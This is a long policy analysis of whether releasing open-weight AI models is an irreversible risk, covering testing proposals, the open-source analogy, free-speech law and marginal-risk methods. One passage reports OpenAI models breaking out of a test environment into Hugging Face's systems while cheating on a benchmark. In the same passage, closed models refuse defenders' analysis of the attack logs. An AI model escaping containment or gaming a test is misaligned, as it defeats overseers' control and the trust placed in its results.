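Anthropic puts the least weight on openness itself. In July 2026 more than 50 companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* interpreted as a response to US worries about Chinese ones. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days later. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote there that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous abilities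 are a public good. He thought open weights could carry more risk, because developers can hardly put guardrails on them, monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argued that barring US businesses from using them would not reduce that risk, since the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

Amodei asked instead for mandatory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He argued that testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous, rather than anyone deciding in advance. He rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against that weapon would take years. He also thought testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might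 join because it too would suffer from AI-made biological weapons.

A single test for all models would be harder for open-weight developers to pass. A company that hosts its model can count classifiers, monitoring and account bans among its safeguards. A test of the same model's released weights would have to exclude those and assume that some users will remove its refusals. Depending on where regulators set the pass mark, mandatory testing could keep the most capable open models unpublished even without a ban. Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain from this. Amodei says that shielding US companies from competition has never been his goal, and that new training methods that separate risky knowledge inside a model may let open models pass.

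Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers, who should open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. They warn against taking the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. The Centre for Future Generations report proposes that government AI safety institutes set the thresholds and tests. Most models would stay open. Above a threshold, vetted researchers could apply to download the weights, much as they do for UK Biobank health data, or use the model in a sandbox without holding the weights. The sandbox better protects against irreversible release, because LLaMA leaked after Meta gave it to vetted researchers. The report also raises the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without access to them. It treats this as a natural consequence of taking the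 risks seriously, and possibly the safest course.

Toh and Jain draw that line now by sorting AI systems into three tiers, for learning, for research and development, and for frontier work. Each system goes in the highest tier that any of four criteria indicates. The criteria are what the system can do, how independently it acts, how much damage a failure in its field could cause, and its purpose and safety record. Weights in the lowest tier could be open. In the highest tier, the public could not download weights, and organisations would get hosted or otherwise controlled access, with their use recorded. An independent evaluation body would set the tiers. If others have shown that a developer's safeguards can be removed, the developer would face the narrowest access its tier permits or a provisional move up a tier. Toh and Jain admit that the science of evaluation is young, that weights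 leak, and that some developers will publish anyway. They claim only that their scheme would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive.

Neither proposal removes the unilateralist's curse by itself, because a company outside the scheme can still publish its weights. Both therefore call for coordination between countries.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, considers it settled that open frontier models are unsafe. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he says that nothing can fix this, because anyone can remove their safeguards. He allows that people may reasonably think the danger worth accepting, and that models had to become more capable than he expected before it mattered. He expects open models to match Mythos within about a year. People could then find and repair enough software flaws in time, or live with the damage, but he has little hope that anyone will make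 the open models themselves safe. He thinks much of the dispute arises because most defenders of open weights do not believe that AI will become much more capable than it already is.

In that piece he mostly asserts that no fix is possible, and the claim is stronger than the evidence he gives. He also does not turn it directly into a policy. In the same issue he separates wishing that everyone would stop doing something from wanting a law against it.

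### Irreversible losses on the other side

Sunstein supports paying something extra to avoid irreversible harm, but he warns that every option may bring irreversible losses. His main example is climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early, but companies cannot recover the money they spend on cleaner equipment, and a country that gives up coal may turn to nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own. He argues that waiting to learn more makes sense only when little is lost by the delay.

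People who wait for open weights lose something. In the example above, a developer with a safe model gives up half of its total benefit by testing for one period. In practice, the losses would include reproducible research, adaptations to languages that large companies neglect, and work by people who cannot send private data to someone else's server. Some of this work would be delayed, and the rest would never happen.

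The more serious objection is that closed control may itself become permanent. Mowshowitz reports that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that concentrated power is the main danger from AI and that access is the "defining question". In the example, waiting beats publishing now by 4.5 when the harm is 300. If there is also a 5% chance that a period of exclusive control will entrench a few companies and cause a lasting loss of 90, the expected loss of 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 cancels that advantage. If the lasting loss would be greater than 90, the developer should publish now. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability or of the size of either loss.

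Weighing the harms and benefits of release on one scale may also be a mistake. Sunstein describes a second sense of irreversibility, in which a loss matters because the thing lost is unlike any possible replacement, as with an extinct species. He thinks people should recognise when they face this kind of loss, but that this does not by itself justify more caution or less. Deaths in a pandemic and the loss of democratic control over a technology are both of this kind, and neither is easy to compare with the benefits of software.

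Mowshowitz responds to the worry that restricting weights concentrates power by arguing that releasing them could lead to even more control. Once dangerous models are public, he argues, governments will respond by controlling everyone who might use them, with something approaching mass surveillance at best and authoritarian rule at worst. He thinks keeping the weights private would have left people freer. This argument depends on his forecast that open models will become dangerous enough to provoke such a response. If they do not, the restrictions would have concentrated control and prevented little harm.

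Advocates of caution also argue that the owner of a closed model can release it later, while nobody can recall weights once they are public. This is technically true, but only the owner can decide to release the model, and a company that profits from being the sole supplier has little reason to. Regulators may also be slow to lift a restriction once they have built an agency to run it. Someone who wants a delay only to learn more could accept an end date, after which the weights come out unless tests have found a specific danger.

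## The reply that all published knowledge is permanent

Defenders of open weights reply that other kinds of publication are also irreversible. Nobody can recall a journal article, a textbook or source code (the human-readable text of a program) once other people have copied it. Open societies let people publish all of these by default, with exceptions for a few subjects. If permanence were enough reason to withhold something, it would also justify withholding chemistry textbooks. Toby Shevlane's remark that a donor of information cannot change their mind was about information of every kind, so defenders could quote it in support of their argument.

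The reply is correct about permanence taken alone, and careful advocates of caution accept that. Seger and colleagues treated permanence as a factor that worsens other dangers. The two sides still disagree about whether weights are similar enough to articles and programs for the same default to apply.

### The open-source analogy in the July 2026 letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter of 24 July that Anthropic declined to sign, compares open weights with open-source software. The signatories recall that open-source pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Software from that movement now supports most of the internet, and the US military relies on it. The signatories think the United States faces a similar choice over AI. They argue that open weights let start-ups and universities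 build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers avoid dependence on a single provider.

About 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, signed the letter on the first day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

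The signatories concede the premise of the case for caution, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still reject prohibition, partly because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

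An incident that same month gave them some support. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model whose provider cannot refuse them. A provider could meet that need by vetting defenders and relaxing its filters for them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, though a company under attack may not have time to apply. The incident is poor evidence about recalling released weights, since the attacking models were OpenAI's own and their weights were not public.

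The letter's weakest point is its standard for intervention, which is that protections should be "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This can work for a hosted model, because a provider that sees a harm can change the model. When weights are published, people already hold copies by the time anyone has demonstrated a harm, so the evidence comes too late for that model. The signatories could fairly answer that a rule based on imagined harms would allow officials to block almost anything. The mandatory testing before release that Amodei proposed lies between those positions. The signatories praise the testing that outsiders can do once they have the weights, but that testing happens after the irreversible release.

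Both sides of the argument have commercial interests, so those interests don't settle it. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and Axios points out that a greater supply of open models could reduce the margins of companies that sell access to closed ones.

### When publication helps defenders

The digital-rights group CDT (2024) used the same analogy in its comments to NTIA, inferring the likely benefits of open models from those of open-source software. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) had questioned this kind of inference four years earlier in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, which asks when publishing research does more for people who want to misuse it than for people trying to stop them.

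Researchers who published models like GPT-2 borrowed their reasons from computer security. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code to help others prepare defences. It argued that malicious people could easily build their own version and that secrecy offers little protection. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University students who recreated GPT-2, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that security researchers often wait before they publish a software flaw.

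Shevlane and Dafoe agreed that these reasons often hold for software flaws, and set out to explain why. They argued that attackers gain from a publication only if they could not get the knowledge another way and are able to use it. Those who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the publication, if an effective defence is possible, and if they can get that defence to everyone who needs it without undue effort or expense.

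Software flaws meet these conditions well. Hackers can often find a flaw without help, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and the internet delivers it to most users automatically. Other fields meet them less well. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. More knowledge of how to make a virus does not always bring protection closer, as there is still no vaccine against HIV. Shevlane and Dafoe's starkest example is uranium enrichment in the 1960s, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

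They tentatively placed AI closer to these harder cases than software is. They argued that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, because AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. Software that detects AI output may help, but Grover's team found that when they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect.

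Their conclusion, which they call preliminary, is a judgement based on a framework and a handful of cases. They also leave out the non-security benefits of publication, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a release could lower security somewhat and still be worth making. But they argue that researchers should not justify publishing a result by saying that someone else will soon publish it, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This objection also applies to the argument that each new release adds little risk.

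The framework helps explain why permanence seems harmless in some fields and frightening in others. The description of a software flaw may stay online for decades while the flaw disappears from nearly every machine. A centrifuge design stays useful as long as nobody has a defence against nuclear weapons. A publication that nobody can recall is therefore most worrying when no later change is likely to make it useless.

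### What lasts in each case

The table applies this test to five kinds of publication.

| Published item | What a user needs | What can blunt it later | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | Skill, equipment and materials | Defences against what it describes | An idea that others can build on |
| Source code | A computer | Patches, for users who install them | The old version, with its flaws |
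| Software exploit (code that attacks a flaw) | A computer and a vulnerable target | Patches to the target | A method that works on fewer systems each year |
| Encryption code | A computer | Advances in code-breaking | The ability to keep messages secret |
| Model weights | Suitable hardware and software to run them | Defences outside the model | The ability to perform many tasks, some not yet discovered |

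To use a paper, a reader has to understand it and do the work it describes, and may also need materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. With weights, the user can skip some of that work, since someone who runs a model that writes exploits does not need to know how to write one. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that the scientific insight in an AI publication is most useful to experts who nearly had it already, while the weights are most useful to people who could never have paid for the training. For a large model, that group would include anyone who can afford a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of processors but not a training run.

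Defenders of open weights often draw a milder contrast with papers, since a file of weights does nothing until someone runs it. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, examines how far an AI system acts. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it produced words and left the next step to the user. Early agents could plan a purchase of vintage trainers, find a seller and buy them if the user had connected a payment method. FIRE concludes that the same system can move back and forth between communicating and acting. A published model can therefore be closer to a book or to a machine depending on what its holder connects it to, which the developer cannot control after release.

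The July signatories chose source code as their comparison, and it is a good one in many respects. Like model weights, code can be run and copied by anyone, and its author cannot withdraw it. The two differ in who suffers from a flaw. People who run a faulty web server want the patch because the flaw harms them, but someone who misuses a model may want to keep its flaws, so other people have to protect themselves without changing the model.

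In cybersecurity, defenders can often catch up. If an open-weight model is good at finding flaws in software, its holders keep that ability permanently. But each flaw that defenders find and repair leaves the model less to exploit, and defenders can run the same model. This is the best case for the letter's argument, and its security passages are mostly about cyberattacks. The signatories do not discuss biological weapons, where Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. A released model that could help someone alter a virus would remain useful for that until medicine caught up. The reply that all knowledge is permanent may therefore be sound for one ability of a model and unsound for another. A developer cannot publish the two abilities separately, but it can try to remove the second before release. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities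 of its Hy4 model before publishing it in November 2026.

Encryption is probably the best precedent for the reply. The US government once required a licence to export encryption software, on security grounds. Strong encryption spread anyway, nobody can withdraw it, and people now depend on it whenever they bank online. But encryption code does one thing, and an expert can read the code to see what that is. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a developer has to test the model to find out what it can do.

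This also weakens the signatories' claim that transparency makes open models secure, as it did for open-source software. Volunteers can read a program line by line. Researchers with a model's weights can run it as often as they like, alter it and study its internal calculations, which hosted access seldom allows, but they learn about it more through experiment and observation, as biologists learn about an organism. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue for moving beyond the open-source analogy, and analyse AI as separate components, including computing power, data, source code and weights, each of which a developer can open or keep closed.

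Two considerations favour the reply. First, weights need hardware and lose much of their value as better models appear, while a good theorem needs no hardware and stays useful. Second, knowledge lets people build new things, whereas someone who has only the weights cannot reconstruct how the developer made them. The technical descriptions that OpenAI published in 2019 allowed other groups to build their own GPT-2, and publications like these have probably done more to spread AI than any single release of weights. Anyone who objects to releasing weights because it is permanent, but accepts laboratories publishing their methods, needs to explain why the two cases differ.

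One answer, only partly convincing, is that published methods spread ability slowly and mainly to organisations with money, which leaves time to prepare, while weights spread it at once to anyone with the hardware. Weights also help people to build, because their holders can use them for distillation, which the July signatories defend as a long-standing way of learning from existing technology. This answer justifies more caution over weights than over papers for as long as training remains expensive. It doesn't show that papers are always safe, and governments have sometimes kept scientific work secret, as with the Manhattan Project, which published very little.

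### Whether weights are speech

The reply also has a legal form in the United States. If weights are speech, the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people publishing them, even if publication is permanent. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) made this argument to NTIA, and CDT warned that policies on open models might have to satisfy the same constraints.

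Both drew on litigation over encryption in the 1990s, which Rozenshtein (2024) describes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required a licence before he could share it, and the State Department refused one for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued. The district court held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and suggested that object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs, was also protected.

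An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code, which it said programmers use to express ideas the way mathematicians use equations. The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled and let Bernstein publish before the court could rule. The case's famous opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court held that code for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

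Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks this reasoning does not apply to weights. He points out that anyone who knows a little Python can read the code for a small model, while even an expert learns nothing from reading the list of numbers the code produces. He sees weights mainly as instructions to a machine. He answers the claim that weights convey information about themselves with an example from Orin Kerr, another legal scholar. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech.

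He allows some exceptions. The government could not ban a video game merely because the file that runs it is unreadable, and a ban on weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use a model. But he thinks most people don't need the weights, because they use hosted models. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed a weakness in that answer, because users of the hosted model lost access overnight. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called the government's order a "prior restraint or a licensing system", meaning that it stopped expression in advance or made it depend on official permission. A person who values AI as a means of expression may want weights because no government can take them back.

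Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the fullest case on the other side. He separates the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from the weights, which he regards as data encoding human speech that the developers chose and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis sees no reason why encoding the compilation as weights should remove its protection. He argues that the choice of data expresses a point of view, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He answers the objection that nobody can read weights by pointing out that nobody can read the marks on a CD either.

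The comparison with a CD is weaker than it looks, because a CD plays back a recording that somebody chose, whereas a model can produce countless answers that its makers never considered. Paradis accepts this difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it matter. He limits his argument to language models and assumes that a protein-folding model would receive only the protection given to scientific data.

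The disagreement affects how hard a restriction would be to defend. Under strict scrutiny, which Paradis favours, the government must show that a law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue for a more lenient test in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defends SB 1047. That 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or take precautions that a developer publishing weights probably could not take. They argue that such a law restricts weights for what they do, not for what they express, so the government need only show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and restrict no more than that interest requires. Paradis notes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. A narrow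 rule against publishing models with proven catastrophic abilities might therefore pass either test, but a general ban on open weights would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny.

Lawyers still have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that it probably protects algorithms but not weights. Vagle, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, October 2026), considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections.

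That advice creates a legal problem for the case for caution. Since nobody can recall weights, a government that wants to prevent their spread has to act before publication, and American courts are most suspicious of restrictions that apply before anyone has spoken. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to forbid a film, to go to court themselves and bear the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would put that burden on developers. If American courts applied the film rules to weights, a US version of their proposal would have to put the burden on the government, and officials would need evidence of a model's dangers before anyone outside the company had used it.

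## The reply that each release adds little risk

A defender of open weights can accept that weights are more dangerous than a textbook and that nobody can recall them, and still ask how much risk releasing them adds. If people could already use web search or another model to do everything the model helps with, publishing it changes little. OpenAI reasoned this way about the full GPT-2 in 2019. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this reasoning into a method. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

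*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. NTIA used the same idea in its 2024 report. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

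Kapoor and colleagues state that release is irreversible but question how much that matters. The harm from a permanent release is the extra harm each year, added up over the years that people keep using copies. If the extra harm is zero every year, the total is zero however long the copies last.

This reply works only if the extra harm stays at zero after the day of release. The extra harm usually falls over time, because better models appear and the old one stops adding anything. But it can also grow. Suppose a developer publishes a model because a rival's hosted model can already do the same things, and the rival then repairs its model or withdraws it, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for nineteen days. The published weights may then be the easiest way left to get those abilities.

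### Six steps, applied to finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. One case they work through is the use of AI to find software flaws automatically.

The analyst first identifies the threat, which here is individual hackers, small groups or states looking for flaws to exploit. The analyst then describes the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. Attackers had also long used automatic tools, including free ones such as Metasploit. Next, the analyst lists existing defences. Companies protect systems in layers, so that one unrepaired flaw does not expose everything, and they pay outsiders who report flaws.

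The analyst asks what open models add only at the fourth step. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. When they showed the code behind a recent vulnerability to ChatGPT and Meta's open-weight Llama 2, both models identified the flaw. A company that hosts a model can monitor its users, but it would struggle to tell which requests to refuse because honest programmers also ask models to find flaws in code.

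The fifth step is to consider how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They can use the same models, and they have better access to the systems they protect. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions behind the answer. In this case, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. On those assumptions, they judged the marginal risk to be low.

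Those assumptions are less reliable now that some models can find and exploit flaws as well as Mythos 5 does. The 2024 judgement may still be right about Llama 2, but it is a poor guide to the risk of releasing the weights of a model close to Mythos 5.

Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk when they applied the method to fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping software had existed for years, and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But open image models let people with no special skill use adapted versions to depict a specific person, and many of the models run on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues saw little hope of stopping the models' spread, and expected people to go on misusing those already released even if later ones had strong safeguards. They thought it more feasible to act against the distribution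 of the images and of models tailored to make them.

### What earlier studies had not compared

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each kind of harm they had found in the literature. Six left out at least part of the analysis. The exception was a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

In the biosecurity study, a 2023 paper, Gopal and colleagues considered whether releasing the weights of future models would give many people access to pandemic viruses. They clearly described the threat that people without training could obtain and make such viruses. But Kapoor and colleagues found that the paper did not explain how a lone attacker might proceed without AI, make a comparison with information already on the internet, or consider defences such as controls on the purchase of raw materials. Kapoor and colleagues found similar gaps in Seger and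 colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, which named no clear attackers and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls an MIT study that lacked such comparisons "a cautionary tale".

Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show on its own that open models increase risk. It also does not show that they don't, so a defender who claims that a release adds little risk needs evidence too. Defenders had some evidence in 2024, because two studies had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

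Evidence about particular open-weight models is still scarce. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones among its uncertainties.

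### Buytaert's two questions

When the evidence is missing, someone has to decide whether the release goes ahead. Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software project Drupal, would let it. Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting open weights. He grants that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release could be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. But he thinks a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

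- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools people already have?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, and not merely move access to another country or another way of distributing the model?

He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed this threshold, but he believed one eventually would.

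Buytaert would regulate AI harms short of catastrophe somewhat as governments regulate driving, with separate rules for carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, hosting sites for file integrity, companies that build products for what those products are allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse. These rules would do little to stop someone who runs a model privately and intends harm, because that person doesn't use the model through a company's product. His two questions are meant for the cases where these rules would fail.

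Buytaert's test depends heavily on the duty he places on developers. A government cannot have clear evidence about a model that nobody has tested properly, and the findings of Paskov and colleagues suggest this would usually be the case. If developers had to run good tests before release, his position would be close to Amodei's. Without that requirement, most releases would pass because the government would lack clear evidence.

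### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make carried a gene for a green fluorescent protein. They had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

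The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). AI did not appear to help, but nine successes are too few to rule out that it did. The result is compatible with AI dividing the success rate by four or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

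Other measures leaned in favour of AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

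The trial gives some support to defenders of open weights, at least for beginners and models of that period. All the models were hosted ones from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was added on 7 August, six weeks after the trial began. The models ran without safety classifiers, which makes them somewhat more like downloaded models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best hosted ones, so people can probably now download models about as capable as those in the trial.

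But the trial compared AI with the web, not open models with closed ones. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it could not show what a trained biologist would gain. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models with specialised biological training make fewer errors.

Ratios can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, the effect of making success 1.4 times as likely depends on how many people are trying to do harm and how many would succeed anyway, and no laboratory trial can measure those numbers.

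### A baseline that rises with each release

Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, but a developer can choose other baselines. OpenAI, for example, compared its gpt-oss models with existing open-weight and hosted ones before releasing them in August 2025. The table lists the main baselines.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The internet and other tools, without AI | Everything AI adds | It counts risk that exists whether or not this developer publishes |
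| The models available on a fixed date | The growth in risk since then | It resembles the real alternatives less each year |
| The developer's own previous model | One step | It hides the total of many small steps |
| Rivals' hosted models | What weights add to hosted access | Rivals can repair or withdraw their models later |
| Rivals' open-weight models | What one more release adds | The baseline rises as stronger models come out |

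*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers' use of marginal risk as widespread and inconsistent, with no shared baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that if every developer compares new models with the most dangerous ones already available, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

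Suppose there are ten successive open-weight releases, and each raises the existing risk by 2%. Together they raise it by 1.02^10 − 1, or about 22%. A regulator who refused only releases that added more than 5% would approve all ten, although the total increase would pass 5% at the third. After 35 such releases, the risk would have doubled.

This can happen with hosted models too, but their providers can retire old models or strengthen their safeguards, which lowers the baseline again. Developers of open-weight models can't do that. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason not to judge an open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, a practice it calls "a slippery slope". Permanence therefore matters even when each release adds little risk, because nobody can lower the accumulated risk by withdrawing earlier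 models.

In other industries, comparing new systems with existing ones usually tightens safety standards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a European transport principle under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing ones, so the standard rises as systems become safer. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more people. By October 2025, at least six of the thirteen AI companies and laboratories with published safety policies had referred to competitors' models when comparing risks. Williams and colleagues accept that marginal risk is a sensible measure in general, partly because it is easier to estimate than total risk.

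Defenders have good replies to the example of ten releases. The figure of 2% is an assumption, and a model that is no more capable than those already public may add no risk. Williams and colleagues say it might still add some, because it may reach new users and because people can combine models with different strengths. The example also assumes that society's defences stay the same. If better defences removed 2% of the risk after each release, the risk after ten would be about 0.4% lower than at the start, and open models can help people build those defences. Whether defences improve that fast is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for software, which people can patch quickly, than for biology.

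Developers can also keep the idea of marginal risk and fix the baseline. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. One example is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. They concede that small increases in risk can add up to large ones, and they suspend any release that crosses certain fixed "red lines", such as those for biological threats.

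Below those lines, Tse and colleagues base precautions on how a model compares with the best closed models. A release that is stronger than those models needs intensive testing and outside audits, while one that is well behind needs much less. As closed models improve, a model of a given strength therefore needs fewer precautions, although it can do as much as before. Tse and colleagues tell developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend should change the threshold for release.

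A fixed limit on total risk is hard to apply to one company, though. If a regulator refuses the tenth release, the risk in the example ends about 19.5% above the start instead of 21.9%. The first nine developers caused most of the increase, and the tenth can reasonably ask why it alone should be refused. A limit works only if someone applies it early, when each release still looks harmless.

### When several developers release together

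A developer may also point to models that rivals have not yet published but probably will. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and publishing them causes 60 units of harm in total, whether one, two or all three companies do it. If each company is certain that the other two will publish, each can correctly say that its own release adds no harm, even though the three releases together cause 60 units.

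The argument is weaker when the company is unsure whether its rivals will publish. If each of its two rivals has an even chance of publishing, and they decide independently, there is a one-in-four chance that neither will, so the company's own release adds an expected harm of 15. If a rival is certain to publish but will take six months, the release adds six months of harm.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting competitors' expected models in the baseline could lead each company to behave recklessly "in part because it reasons that its competitors will behave recklessly". The forecasts of competitors' models may still be right. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A defender could say that OpenAI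 would have achieved very little by holding back. Buytaert makes the same point to governments by asking whether blocking a release would reduce the danger.

The argument that a release adds little risk is stronger when it relies on models people can already download than on models rivals are expected to release soon. Nobody can withdraw published models, so irreversibility helps someone defending a new release here, because the existing models are sure to remain available. Rivals may change their plans, especially if other companies hold back. For expected releases, Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to consider what the whole field should do is therefore more suitable than a separate calculation by each company, although one company cannot make the others follow it.

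### Abilities that nobody has tested for

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers known misuse but not "unknown unknowns". The method also can't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and they chose not to consider AI takeover. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control over AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does, and say they will add it if such evidence appears.

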